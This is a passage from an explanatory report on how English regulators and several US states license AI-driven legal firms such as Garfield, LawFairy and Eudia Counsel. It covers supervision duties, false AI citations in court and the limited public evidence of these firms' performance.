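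The decision also leaves Garfield with little need for the argument. If a solicitor may delegate litigation tasks to an unqualified employee, it would be surprising if the solicitor could not use software for the same tasks. The harder question is how closely the solicitor must control the software.

### Delegating to software

The Court of Appeal's official summary does not mention software. In the Law Society Gazette, Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's Technology and Law Committee, wrote that AI raises a question Mazur "could not itself answer", which is when a system stops being a lawyer's tool and starts, in substance, to run part of the case. Datoo's examples are a system that selects the next procedural step, writes the court documents or triggers their filing, with only nominal review by a lawyer. Datoo doubts that such a lawyer is really conducting the litigation, and compares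 the lawyer to a fuse, which doesn't direct the current but burns out when something goes wrong.

Garfield's system does all of those things, but at least the part that runs on fixed rules seems to work under a solicitor's direction. Young worked out the steps of a small claim and the software follows them, even if Young did that work months before the plumber uploaded an invoice.

The SRA seems to accept this kind of direction when the work goes to people. It revised its supervision guidance in June 2026, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. The SRA's *Effective supervision* requires a solicitor to be able to show that they have directed the progress of each case, either through instructions for that case or through a standard process that sends anything unusual to a supervisor. The guidance also allows firms to build the delegation into a case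 management system.

An AI agent that made its own plan for each case would be harder to defend on this basis, because no solicitor would have chosen the steps. The guidance lists signs that an unauthorised person has taken over a case, such as making substantive decisions, determining strategy or dealing with the court as if responsible for the litigation. A capable agent could easily do all three. If an employee did them, the SRA could act against the employee as well as the solicitor and the firm, but if an agent did them, it could act only against the solicitor and the firm.

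Other parts of the guidance are a poor fit for software of any kind. It says that supervision should always include some direct discussion between the supervisor and the person doing the work. Solicitors must also make sure that the people they manage are competent and keep their knowledge up to date. A supervisor can check less of an employee's work as the employee builds up a good record, but it is less clear how far a supervisor can rely on a record when the software changes. If Garfield replaced its language model tomorrow, a year of good drafts from the old model would be little evidence of how well the new one drafts. A cautious supervisor might go back to reading everything for a while, as they would with a new trainee.

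The guidance's short passage on AI requires firms to give AI-assisted work "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement", and an authorised individual to retain ultimate responsibility. It does not specify whether reviewing a sample is enough. For human staff, a small sample may be reasonable if the work is low-risk and standardised, provided the sample includes work the employee did not ask the supervisor to look at. High-risk work may require the supervisor to know something about every file. The SRA gives the example of a firm that did a lot of high-risk work, some of it paid for by legal aid, and checked only a small part because there was too much to read. The SRA would not accept this and told the firm to pay for more supervision.

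By that standard, Garfield's solicitors could sensibly read every reply to a counterclaim but only a sample of the £2 reminders. The right proportion is harder to judge for documents in between, such as undefended claim forms. Young has said he would recruit more solicitors if Garfield produced more documents than he could look at.

### How much of the work reaches court

Young also argued that much of Garfield's work falls outside the conduct of litigation. In his experience, letters before action lead to payment or some other resolution about 70% to 80% of the time. The parties in Mazur largely agreed that work before a claim, including letters to the other side, was unlikely to count as conducting litigation, although the court did not hear full argument on the point. Once a claim has begun, documents in defended cases take the longest to check. Young said official statistics show that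 2% to 5% of cases are defended.

If both figures held for Garfield, 1,000 unpaid invoices would produce 200 to 300 court claims, of which between four and 15 would be defended. A small team of solicitors could read every page of the defended claims.

But the SRA's codes apply to all the legal services that a licensed firm provides, reserved or not, so Young went too far when he said that the earlier work was "not within the regulatory framework in any event". An unlicensed company could send the same letters without the SRA's involvement, but if Garfield's reminders went to the wrong companies, the SRA could discipline it without having to show that anyone had conducted litigation.

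The low rate of defended claims is also weaker evidence of the software's accuracy than it seems, because many debtors never respond to a claim. The creditor then wins by default, and nobody on the other side checks whether the software got it right. A frightened or disorganised debtor may not defend even a wrong claim.

### An AI with no solicitor behind it

Mazur concerned people working for a solicitor. The position is different for people who go to court without a lawyer, known as litigants in person. They have a personal right to conduct their own case but, according to the Court of Appeal's summary, no right to delegate it to an unauthorised third party. Two earlier cases show how this applies to businesses that offer to help them.

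In Ndole Assets v Designer M&E Services (2018), a company suing without a lawyer used an unregulated business to serve its claim. Legal Futures' *Unlawful service of claim by unregulated person still valid* reports that this was unlawful, but that the Court of Appeal refused to punish the client because the Act's sanctions apply to whoever did the work without authorisation. The court distinguished purely mechanical tasks, such as a postal worker delivering a letter that contains a claim form, from tasks for which the helper has assumed responsibility. Which category a business's work falls into is a matter of fact and degree.

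Baxter v Doble (2023) concerned Sarah Doble, a CILEX member who ran an unregulated business that helped a landlord evict a tenant. Legal Futures' *Unregulated paralegal firm “conducted litigation” in possession claim* says the High Court found that Doble had conducted litigation, even though she had not gone on the court record as the landlord's representative or written to the court on headed paper. She escaped liability under a defence in the Act because the judge accepted that she did not know, and had no good reason to suspect, that she was committing an offence. According to Lawton, the tenant seems to have made the application, which was for contempt of court.

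If a tenant asks a chatbot to explain an eviction notice, then writes and files a defence, the tenant is conducting the case. The chatbot's owner has given legal advice, which anyone may do. Drafting the court papers for a fee, however, could fall under a different reserved activity. An online service that only submits the finished form is probably in a similar position to the postal worker.

An AI agent could do much more. Suppose a company offers to take over the tenant's case, and its agent decides what to argue, files the defence and responds to the landlord's next move while the tenant is at work. The agent can't commit an offence, but the company could, and its business starts to look much like Doble's. Keeping its name off the court papers would not protect it, and a line in the terms of service saying that the user remains responsible probably wouldn't either, if the facts showed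 otherwise. Since Baxter is now well known, a company with a legal team would also find it harder to say that it could not have known it was committing an offence.

The answer is less clear if the tenant runs a free model on a laptop and tells it to handle everything. No business has assumed responsibility for the case, so the tenant probably counts as conducting it with an unusually powerful tool. But the tenant may have no more control over the case than if a company had run the agent.

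Under current law, a licensed firm may use software to take formal steps in court proceedings if it supervises the software properly. An unlicensed company that lets the same software take those steps risks prosecution. This gives developers a reason to seek a licence or find a law firm that already has one. The quality of supervision also matters a great deal, because the legal difference between the two cases depends on the supervising solicitor.

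### What happens to lawyers who rely on AI

The SRA issued a warning notice on 17 August 2026 after it saw more AI problems. According to New Law Journal's *SRA sounds warning over AI misuse as reports & investigations mount*, it had received 42 reports of possible misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, some from senior judges and others from solicitors who reported themselves. It was investigating inaccurate citations, poor supervision and breaches of confidentiality.

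Under the SRA's notice *Misuse of AI* (2026), solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepare it. A supervisor may be in breach if a junior colleague puts false citations before a court without adequate review. Solicitors who fail to have proper regard to the notice risk disciplinary action, although it creates no special offence for AI.

Its main example is the 2025 High Court case of Ayinde, a claim against the London borough of Haringey in which the claimant's lawyers cited cases that did not exist. The solicitor and the barrister both faced an application for a wasted costs order, which would make them, not their client, pay the costs they had caused. The court also referred both to their professional regulators. It said referral was likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer put false citations before a court, whether or not AI was the cause. According to the SRA, blaming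 the AI would not have been a suitable defence.

In another case the notice describes, BCP v A Mother (2026), an unregistered barrister also cited cases invented by AI. The court accepted that she had not meant to mislead it but was concerned that she played down what she had done.

These cases suggest that personal accountability works well for fake citations. The other side looks up the case and can't find it, and the lawyer who relied on it is easy to identify. Garfield's system does not propose case law, so it should avoid this mistake. Its likelier mistakes, such as a missed defence or a misread date, are much harder to notice. A judge who sees a weak claim from a small business has little reason to suspect the software and report Young to the SRA. So the figure of 42 reports in a year probably reflects which AI errors are easy to spot more than how many there are.

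### What a wronged client can do

The plumber who lost out over the leaking boiler should complain to Garfield first. If that fails, the plumber can usually go to the Legal Ombudsman, which is free and can order compensation. The Ombudsman takes complaints from individuals and very small businesses, so a sole trader qualifies, but many of the medium-sized companies and law firms that Garfield also serves do not. They would have to sue Garfield for negligence. The plumber could also sue, though a dispute over a few hundred pounds would probably lead back to the small claims court.

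A report to the SRA might lead to discipline, but the SRA does not compensate clients for poor work, and the Compensation Fund is mainly for missing money. If the fault lay in a language model Garfield had bought from another company, Garfield might try to recover its losses from that company, but the plumber would not have to get involved.

The plumber's approval of the draft would be a weak defence for Garfield here. Garfield could argue that the plumber read the claim, knew about the leak and told it to go ahead, but the plumber went to a law firm because they did not know the law.

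The building company has fewer options because it is not Garfield's client. It can defend the claim or, if it missed the deadline, ask the court to set the default judgment aside. It can also report the firm to the SRA, which takes an interest in how firms treat opponents. In a fictional example from the SRA's supervision guidance, a claims firm sends large numbers of identical letters, ignores information it has already received, and is fined £30,000.

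Complaints about lawyers usually concern whether a lawyer's decision was reasonable. In the Law Society of Scotland's *Authorising the algorithm*, San Miguel described Garfield as a structure in which "the first move is not human input but human oversight". If software drafted the claim and nobody at the firm read it, there may be no decision about the leak to examine. An employee could at least explain why the leak had seemed unimportant, whereas a language model's explanation may not be the real reason.

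The plumber paid for competent legal work and has the document as evidence. If a competent lawyer would have dealt with the leak, the firm should be liable to compensate the plumber, whether a solicitor or a language model made the omission.

It is harder to decide whether the SRA should discipline Young. Suppose he had tested the system thoroughly and chosen a sensible sample, but the sample did not include this claim. Punishing him for one bad draft would seem harsh. But if the SRA did not punish him, being responsible for "anything that goes wrong" would mean less than it sounds. The guidance says that negligence does not always prove a failure in supervision.

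The best answer is probably to look for the lawyer's judgment at an earlier stage, when somebody decided how the system would work and how much of its output to check. The SRA does this in another of its fictional examples. A property law firm used a detailed template to advise clients on their leases, and kept using it after the developer changed the terms. The partner in charge had not taught the paralegals how to use the template, did not sample their work and did not investigate when clients first complained. The mistake lasted more than five years, and the firm was fined £15,000. The partner was at fault for relying on a system she never checked, even though she had not written the bad advice herself.

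That approach would work for Garfield too, but it depends on records. The SRA expects solicitors to write down why they chose their supervision arrangements, and it can ask to see those records. A client normally sees only their own case, so the plumber would know about one bad claim but not whether 300 other clients had received the same mistake. The Ombudsman might not know either if only one of them complained. Somebody at the firm or the SRA has to check the cases for a pattern.

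## Which firms followed, and how well have they worked?

In February 2026, nine months after announcing Garfield's licence, the SRA authorised LawFairy, a second law firm whose software does most of the legal work. LawFairy uses fixed rules to assess whether people qualify for a British visa, settlement or nationality. If those rules cover the whole case, the customer can get the answer directly, apparently without a lawyer reading it first.

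### A £149 immigration assessment

LawFairy's founder, Raj Panasar, learnt to code and left his partnership at the international law firm Hogan Lovells in 2021 to build the system. According to Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, a customer pays £149 for an eligibility report, and the software can also create some of the application documents. By November 2026 the software covered more than 70 immigration and nationality routes, as Rose (2026) reported in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*. Immigration advice is not one of the six reserved activities, but a separate 1999 Act restricts who may give it.

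Whether an engineer on a work visa can settle in Britain may depend on how long they have lived there, how many days they have spent abroad and how much they earn. LawFairy can test each of these facts against a number in the immigration rules. If the engineer then wants advice or help with the application, LawFairy refers them to an outside solicitor, who charges separately. LawFairy does not plan to give this advice itself. By November, its referral panel had 12 law firms and a few consultant solicitors.

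Panasar told Legal Futures that he and others, including immigration lawyers, had tested the system thousands of times and that it therefore needs no ongoing supervision. If a new statute or court ruling changes the law, he edits the rules. This position is bolder than Garfield's, but it has some logic, because a deterministic system gives the same answer to the same facts unless somebody changes the code. But thousands of tests can't cover every combination of facts across 70 routes, and each edit could introduce a new mistake.

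Panasar called the SRA's process "rigorous". He said the turning point came when the regulator understood that the rules were built into the system and that anyone could audit its decisions. Insurers reacted in the same way. The SRA told Thomas that it had authorised LawFairy as it would any other law firm.

LawFairy Services Limited holds the licence and sells the assessments. According to LawFairy's announcement, a separate company, LawFairy Limited, develops the technology and licenses it to the firm. The SRA does not regulate LawFairy Limited. A customer who received a wrong answer would have a claim against the licensed firm, whichever company had written the faulty rule.

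Journalists disagree about whether LawFairy is an AI firm. Legal Futures called it "non-AI", the Law Society Gazette called it "AI-based", and Global Legal Post called it "AI-powered". The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI. Expert systems like LawFairy's belong to an older branch of the field, sometimes called symbolic AI. Panasar avoids the term "AI" because most people now associate it with LLMs. Customers also deal with generative AI, the kind that produces text, in LawFairy's interface, but it does not decide whether they qualify.

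### Fixed rules against language models

Panasar argues that AI that produces statistically likely answers is "fundamentally unsuitable for regulated legal work", because a legal outcome is either right or wrong. He also told Legal Futures that such models draw heavily on the past, so they would struggle when the law changes. His system, by contrast, records how it reached each conclusion. His first argument is strong when the legal test is a number, such as a visa's minimum salary, because two applicants with the same salary should always get the same answer.

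Young replies that a hybrid can work. He told Thomas that Garfield has far fewer hallucinations because its fixed rules constrain the LLMs. Garfield leaves deadlines and financial limits to ordinary code, so Panasar's criticism applies only to the rest of its work, such as answering a customer who says the boiler leaked. Nobody could write a rule in advance for every complaint a customer might make. LawFairy avoids this problem by leaving such work to solicitors.

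Fixed rules can also produce wrong answers. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, told Thomas that the law is not always deterministic. A system may miss an exception or a discretion that applies to someone's circumstances but is not captured in its rules. For example, the engineer might have spent too many days abroad because a parent was dying. If officials can excuse an absence for a compelling reason, the software needs to include a question about why the engineer was away. If its developers left that question out, it will give the same wrong answer to everyone in that position, and the record of its reasoning will still look sound.

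LawFairy tries to deal with this. Its head of commercial, Sebastian Jenks, said the system flags cases for human input if they depend on judgement, such as whether an applicant is credible or whether a refusal would interfere too much with their family life. It also advises vulnerable users to get help earlier. This should work for the kinds of difficulty that LawFairy's lawyers anticipated, but Lund's objection is mostly about the ones they missed.

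The interface could also introduce errors. If the generative AI helps turn a customer's account into the facts that the rules test, it could make the same kind of mistake as Garfield's document reader, and the system would then apply the rules correctly to incorrect facts.

Panasar is right about thresholds and time limits, and Garfield's design suggests that Young agrees. But Panasar goes too far in saying that legal outcomes are simply right or wrong, since his own firm sends cases that require judgment to people.

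### The wider market

The SRA's ordinary licence does not distinguish AI firms from others, so any count depends on how firms describe themselves. At least one more firm, Conclusive Legal, has joined Garfield and LawFairy. It launched on 24 November 2026 as part of a "small but growing band" of AI-driven firms regulated by the SRA, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026).

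Conclusive takes on larger court claims than Garfield does, for fixed fees. It charges £12,265 to take a typical mid-sized case to trial, excluding barrister and court fees. Its founder, Jessica Fitzgerald, compares the AI to a junior lawyer who produces first drafts, and says a solicitor checks everything before it leaves the firm. Her claim that there is "no room" for hallucinations, because the system relies on a constantly updated set of trusted sources, is too confident. Good sources make a language model less likely to invent a case, but it can still misdescribe a real one.

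Fitzgerald reported that the system had found all but one of 152 issues planted in a document. That result is encouraging and more specific than anything Garfield or LawFairy has offered. But the firm ran the test itself, on a single document, and Fitzgerald did not say how many false alarms the system raised. The test also covered only issues that somebody had already thought of.

Lina, which opened a law firm in Brussels this autumn, uses AI agents for most of the preparation of its legal work. It plans to seek an English licence in 2027, according to *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS* (Hilborne, 2026). Its co-founder said that turning a technology company into a law firm was "much easier" in England and Wales than in Belgium.

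Several AI firms that handle house sales have gone to a different regulator, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers (CLC), which regulates specialist property lawyers. One of them, Keith, uses a network of 38 specialised AI agents. In Legal Futures' *Meet Keith*, Keith's co-founder Andy Shovel said the CLC "might be the better option" for disruptive technology. The CLC also lets a firm act for both buyer and seller under strict rules. Shovel expected to automate about 80% of the process, with people handling critical steps such as transferring money, at least at first. He thought the regulator would probably want more human oversight than the firm needed, but said he was happy to provide it.

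Koala Legal, which the CLC licensed in April 2026, has a different rule for when a person must check the AI's work. Its AI files incoming documents, orders property searches and answers clients' questions by WhatsApp. *AI-driven conveyancing start-up set to expand nationally* (Rose, 2026) reports that a conveyancer looks at anything that goes to the other side. A client could therefore receive a wrong update about their purchase that no lawyer has seen. The damage would probably be small if the update was about a delayed search, but much greater if it was about the date by which the client had to move out.

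Other firms operate without a licence. Kyra Law handles commercial work for start-ups, such as routine funding rounds, and took on more than 150 clients in about six months. Its co-founder Joey Irwin said that everything the firm sends out goes through a qualified solicitor. The firm itself is not currently regulated, according to *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"* (Rose, 2026). The SRA's insurance rules for law firms therefore don't cover its clients.

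The government seems comfortable with this mixture. It recently gave four examples of companies that use AI to improve access to justice, and only LawFairy was a regulated firm (Rose, 2026, *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*). The others were amicable, a divorce service that is setting up a regulated law firm; Valla, an employment law service; and Contend, whose AI assistant explains people's rights and helps them prepare documents.

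### How much money has Garfield recovered?

Garfield has held an SRA licence the longest of these firms, but most of what is publicly known about its record comes from Garfield itself. By summer 2026, Garfield said clients had started more than 600 claims on its platform and it had "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000 for them in just over a year. The law firm Slaughter and May repeated both figures in an article about Garfield.

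These figures show that people are using the service, but not how often it works, because Garfield has not said how much money the clients were trying to recover. The total comes to roughly £830 per claim started, which would be excellent if the average debt were £1,000 and poor if it were £5,000. Some of the claims were presumably still in progress too.

"Resolved" is also vague. A creditor who is owed £3,000 and accepts £1,800 has resolved a £3,000 dispute but recovered only £1,800. Garfield could make the figure much more useful by separating the money that reached clients from the value of disputes that ended in some other way.

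Garfield may not be responsible for all the money recovered, since some debtors would have paid after one more phone call. Young told Legal Futures that many other law firms also find that letters before action usually lead to payment or some other resolution. If so, Garfield's advantage at that stage is its price, since it charges £7.50 for a letter that works about as well as a solicitor's.

### The first win in court

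Garfield's best-known case is a £7,000 claim by Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, against a hospitality business that had not paid her fees. The judge at Wandsworth County Court awarded her the full sum and dismissed the business's counterclaim after a three-hour hearing, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*.

Reports differ on the date, probably because the trial took place in May 2026 and Taquidir won in June. Irish Legal News' *England* put the hearing in May, while the Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026) said on 24 June that the award had come "earlier this month". Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* mentioned a reserved judgment, meaning the judge gave the decision some time after the hearing.

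Garfield's system did a lot of the work. According to Slaughter and May, it prepared the letter before the claim, the claim itself, the response to the defence and counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial bundle. Shortly before the trial, Garfield hired a barrister, Dominic Li, to argue the case. Li said Garfield's preparation had helped to present the case clearly and efficiently, but that the advocacy remained "a fundamentally human exercise".

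Legal Cheek wrote that no lawyer had handled the work before trial. This seems to conflict with Young's account that a lawyer checks any document an LLM has helped create. It is safer to say that software prepared the case, a lawyer at the firm probably reviewed the documents, and a barrister presented the case.

The win shows that Garfield can take a contested claim to trial, which makes it better evidence than another claim over an unpaid invoice would have been. Li said the case depended on whether the parties had made an oral agreement and what its terms were. An expert system can't settle that question by comparing a date with a time limit, and the other side had good reason to look for mistakes in the papers.

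The case does not show how often Garfield would win. The judge did not comment on the firm's role, and a creditor with honest witnesses and a good barrister can win with mediocre documents. If Young's estimates of how many debts reach court and how many debtors then fight the claim held for Garfield, opponents would defend only two to nine of its 600 claims. That is far too few to calculate a reliable success rate, even if Garfield published every result.

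### A trainee against Garfield

By Young's account, the SRA was content for Garfield to perform as well as a reasonably competent human. The closest thing to a public test of that standard came from *Dispatches*, a Channel 4 documentary series, in autumn 2025. The programme asked a trainee solicitor, Charlotte Jaques, and Garfield to prepare a claim form and particulars of claim for a builder who was owed £4,500. Legal Futures reported the results:

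| | Trainee | Garfield |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Four hours | Under ten minutes |
| Price, including VAT | £1,080 | £120 |
| Assessor's choice | Preferred | "A good attempt" |

The assessor, Zainab Zaeem, did not know who had written which documents. She chose the trainee's because they contained more information and thought Garfield's would leave the judge with "quite a few questions".

The comparison used one claim and one assessor, so it can't establish much about Garfield's general quality. The assessor, Zaeem, was also Jaques's supervisor. Even without a name on the documents, she might have recognised her trainee's style or preferred the way her own firm sets out a claim. The programme compared the drafts, not their results in court, where the extra information might have made no difference.

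Still, the comparison used the same facts, and Garfield lost on quality. That should make people a little cautious about Young's remark that lawyers rarely need to adjust its work, because a reviewer may approve a draft as good enough to send without noticing that another would have been better.

The builder said he would choose Garfield anyway because of the price. The trainee's work would have cost 24% of the debt, and Garfield's less than 3%. He would probably have to pay the fee himself even if he won, so spending £960 more on a better document makes sense only if it greatly improves his chance of success. For many small debts, the realistic alternatives to Garfield are a claim the creditor writes alone or no claim at all, and nobody on the programme tested Garfield against either.

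### LawFairy's first completed case

LawFairy has much less of a record. In November 2026 it announced its first successfully completed case for a consumer, a Swiss national it called Tony. Tony came to LawFairy after discovering that an immigration adviser had prepared the application in the wrong visa category. LawFairy identified the right category and, the same day, put Tony in touch with Jasmine Ashley-Tagoe, a consultant solicitor. She took the corrected application forward, and Tony got the visa in September, according to Rose.

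The case illustrates the service well, since a £149 report told Tony which route to use and why. But Ashley-Tagoe found other unresolved issues, so the visa depended on her work as well as the software's. LawFairy chose which case to publicise, and a single success is almost no evidence of how often the system recommends the wrong route. Rose said the consumer service was at an early stage and the firm was still testing it.

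### Missing evidence

None of these accounts gives an error rate for either firm's live work, the number of client complaints, or any SRA evaluation of the firms' performance since licensing. The SRA meets Garfield every quarter, so it may well know more than it has published.

The biggest gap in the figures above is the effect on defendants. A Garfield client who receives £2,000 counts as a success for the firm whether or not the other side owed the money. Someone who got a frightening letter and paid a bill they could have disputed would not appear in any of the figures. It would help to know how many people later asked a court to set aside a default judgment that Garfield had obtained, and how many succeeded. Those numbers would still leave out people who paid before the claim reached court.

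LawFairy's mistakes could be just as hard to see. If the software wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a visa, they may never apply. The Home Office would have no refusal to record, and the customer might never discover the mistake.

Outside records can make a firm look much smaller than its press release does. Alecto, another conveyancing firm that the CLC regulates, announced in November 2026 that it had reached £6 million in annualised revenue and had acted on more than £1 billion of property transactions. In *AI-native conveyancing firm raises £15m in seed funding*, Rose (2026) compared this with Land Registry statistics, which showed that Alecto had made 23 applications about registered land in October, while one of its largest competitors had made 10,396. This doesn't prove that Alecto's claims were false, because the two sets of figures measure different things and applications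 may arrive some time after a firm takes on the work.

A fair assessment would also need error figures for ordinary law firms, which make mistakes with AI too. Pinsent Masons, a large conventional firm, reported itself to the SRA in 2026 after it misled the High Court by relying on an AI system's search results, according to Slaughter and May. Garfield might make fewer errors than its human competitors, but nobody outside Garfield, except perhaps the SRA, has the data to find out.

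### The AI Growth Lab

On 8 June 2026 the government launched an advisory AI Growth Lab and chose legal services as its first sector. Its announcement, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, calls the Lab a sandbox, a scheme in which businesses can test new services with help from regulators. The SRA, the CLC and the Legal Services Board take part, along with the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Legal technology companies, law firms and conveyancers can apply. Applications were open by 3 August, when the government published its guidance, *Advisory AI Growth Lab* (2026).

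The Lab could help a company whose problem falls under several regulators. For example, a conveyancing firm might want to know whether an AI agent may read a seller's bank statements, which raises questions about both data protection and professional confidentiality. The regulators also hope to find rules that create unintended obstacles and to learn what good oversight of AI looks like.

The announcement says that joining the Lab does not count as authorisation, approval or endorsement, and that legal and regulatory requirements "will remain the same". Some sandboxes waive rules for participants, but this one only gives advice. An unlicensed company in the Lab that wanted to conduct customers' litigation would still have to apply to the SRA or another legal regulator for a licence.

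The SRA can relax some of its own rules without the Lab, as it explained in its *Response to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, written for the government's consultation on the idea. In April 2025, just before announcing Garfield's licence, the SRA gave solicitors employed by Valla a two-year waiver so that they could carry out AI-assisted claims management. The waiver changed what those solicitors could do without licensing Valla itself, which is still unregulated. The SRA's innovation team had also worked with Garfield.

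The SRA supported the idea of a sandbox and suggested that it might be well placed to help run a pilot, since it oversees about 90% of the regulated legal market. It thought a sandbox could produce practical evidence on confidentiality, insurance and liability, concerns that make firms hesitate to use AI. It wanted the scheme to focus on clearly defined problems, apply the rules flexibly and in proportion to the risk, and keep some "red lines" to protect consumers, but did not say where they should be.

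The SRA also pointed out that regulators can't do all of this alone. They can adjust their own rules, but if an Act of Parliament is the obstacle, the government would have to manage any change to the law and the risks that came with it. The Legal Services Act restricts who may conduct litigation, so neither an SRA waiver nor advice from the Lab could let an unlicensed company's AI agent take over a customer's court case.

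## How do American states treat AI legal services?

Daniel Long, one of Garfield's two founders, is a physicist rather than a lawyer, so most American states would bar him from owning any part of a law firm. The founders couldn't avoid this problem by selling Garfield's help without a law firm, because most states treat legal advice from an unlicensed person or company as the unauthorised practice of law. In England and Wales, anyone may give legal advice.

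Under Washington State's traditional rules, which are typical, only individuals licensed by the state's Supreme Court could own law firms, share legal fees or practise law, according to the state's bar association (WSBA). The ownership rule, usually numbered 5.4 in a state's code of conduct, exists to stop investors from influencing lawyers' advice. The ban on unauthorised practice protects the public from incompetent advisers and also protects lawyers from competition. People may represent themselves, but an unlicensed friend may not represent them.

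States used to be less strict. In 1842 New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026). Illinois was already more cautious. In 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, saying the law protected people from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Companies later began to compete with lawyers, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services to customers.

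Each state makes its own rules for legal services, so reform has come one state at a time. Arizona, Utah and Washington have all turned to entity regulation, but they have relaxed different rules.

### Arizona lets outsiders own law firms

The Arizona Supreme Court voted unanimously to abolish Rule 5.4 in August 2020, according to the *Annual Report of the Committee on Alternative Business Structures* (2025). Since January 2021, a business with non-lawyer owners or managers has been able to apply for a licence as an alternative business structure (ABS), a name borrowed from England. It needs the licence before it can employ or work with lawyers to serve outside clients, according to the State Bar of Arizona's *Frequently Asked Questions* page.

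The applicant has to explain what the licence is for, such as improving access to legal services or raising capital. Anyone with decision-making authority or a large enough stake must submit a separate application. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration § 7-209* (2025) raised the ownership threshold from 10% to 25%. A committee appointed by the chief justice reviews the application and makes a recommendation, and the court decides.

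Every ABS needs a compliance lawyer, a role similar to the English COLP. The lawyer must belong to the Arizona bar, have decision-making authority in the firm and have a clean recent disciplinary record, and may serve no more than three firms. The 2025 amendments also require compliance lawyers to supervise the firm "independently and actively" and to audit its policies and procedures twice a year. They must report serious breaches to the State Bar and keep the audit reports, but the rule doesn't require them to send the reports to anyone.

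The Arizona Supreme Court considers who will serve as a firm's compliance lawyer. In *Alternative Business Structure Application of Forward Slash Law, LLC* (2026), it refused a licence that a divided committee had recommended, because the proposed compliance lawyer had too little experience. The firm may reapply with someone else.

Arizona can require a firm to operate consistently with what it said in its application, a safeguard missing from Garfield's public licence terms. In the Arizona Supreme Court's *Alternative Business Structure Application of Casium Legal, LLC* (2026), the committee recommended the firm on that condition, and the court approved it. If Garfield had a similar condition and had told the SRA that clients would approve every step, it could lose its licence for quietly dropping client approval. An Arizona firm also needs the committee's approval to change the purpose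 of its licence.

But Arizona is much laxer about insurance. A firm only has to declare each year whether it has professional liability cover, and the State Bar publishes the answer. If an uninsured firm's software missed the same deadline in hundreds of cases, the clients might recover very little. None of these requirements involves testing the software.

### Has Arizona already licensed AI firms?

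The programme grew from 19 licensed firms in 2022 to 114 at the end of 2024 and 136 by April 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April 2026 that Arizona had approved more than 150 applications, though some of those firms may since have given up their licences. The court ruled on 18 more applications between May and mid-July and refused at least one, Forward Slash's, according to the Arizona Supreme Court's *2026 Administrative Orders* (2026).

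The committee classed 47 of the 51 firms licensed in 2024 as traditional law firms. It has no separate category for AI, so its figures can't show how many licensees depend on AI.

The clearest example is Eudia Counsel, the law firm of a legal technology company. The court approved it in June 2025, according to a news report that Eudia republished. Fortune (2025) quotes the company's chief executive, Omar Haroun, calling it "the first AI-native law firm", although Garfield had held its licence for about three months by then. Eudia Counsel is aimed at companies that want to control their legal costs, so its clients are probably better at spotting bad legal work than a plumber.

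JusticeDirect, another Arizona ABS, is more like Garfield. It helps individuals and small businesses with small claims, disputes with landlords and letters demanding payment, according to a letter from its founder that the court filed with Bell's *ACJA Forum Comment* (2026). Clients answer plain-language questions, and the system produces paperwork for the court. The founder says it does this through guided interviews, which could run on fixed rules like LawFairy's, so JusticeDirect may not be an AI firm as most people now use the term.

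In June 2025 Arizona's court licensed Eudia Counsel, a business that uses AI heavily, through a programme designed to change who can own law firms. In April 2026 Thomas reported for the International Bar Association that no other jurisdiction had yet followed the SRA's approach in authorising AI-enabled firms. The Arizona licence contradicts that claim if it is taken literally, but Thomas also mentioned reforms in Arizona and Utah that allow technology-based models, so the claim was probably meant more narrowly. The SRA said publicly that an AI service could meet its rules, and there is no sign that Arizona's court has made a similar statement.

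Some Canadian provinces also have legal sandboxes, according to a lawyer Thomas interviewed, but the article doesn't name any AI service they have admitted.

### Utah relaxes the rules on who can practise

An Arizona compliance lawyer must make sure that only authorised people practise law. Utah went further in 2020, when its Supreme Court launched a regulatory sandbox that lets businesses test services that would otherwise break the rules on ownership or unauthorised practice. In principle, these services could include software that advises people with no lawyer involved.

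The sandbox sorted services into tiers by how far they departed from ordinary legal practice. A law firm with a few outside investors would be in a low tier, and software working without a lawyer would be in the highest. Participants had to report on the services they delivered and the complaints they received, so that the regulator could watch for harm and step in if needed.

The results look good. IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* found 14 complaints in more than 76,000 services up to January 2024, nine of which involved the kinds of harm the sandbox was set up to track. IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, developed the model on which Utah largely based its sandbox, so it is not neutral. But a Stanford study found similar numbers, with 20 complaints by April 2025.

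But clients can't complain about bad advice they don't notice. Utah's three quality audits are better evidence because they examined the services themselves. The auditors found no material or substantial harm and judged the work at least satisfactory.

The audits focused on services in the moderate tier, so they provide little evidence about AI that works alone. Few participants seem to have tried using AI this way. Lawyers were involved in 72% of the sandbox's delivery models at first and 79% later.

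Utah then narrowed the scheme. From September 2024 it rejected for-profit businesses that offered only immigration services, and it began to weigh a company's impact in Utah against its reach elsewhere. At the end of 2024 the court closed the part of the sandbox meant for firms that only wanted outside owners. Participation fell from 39 businesses in 2022 to 11 in April 2025.

Taylor Bell, an Arizona lawyer who sits on the state's ABS committee, calls this a cautionary tale about rules that drive away good firms along with bad ones. Bell may be right, but the drop in numbers doesn't prove it, because some of the businesses had little to do with Utah and others no longer needed the sandbox once they could get an Arizona licence. Rocket Lawyer, an online legal services company, left shortly before the new rules began, a few months after Arizona licensed it.

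### Washington has yet to license anyone

Washington's Supreme Court approved a pilot in December 2024. Its *Order No. 25700-B-721* allows companies and non-profits without lawyer owners to offer legal services under monitored conditions. The pilot will run for ten years from when the first business is approved, according to LawNext's *Seeking to Expand Access to Justice* (2024).

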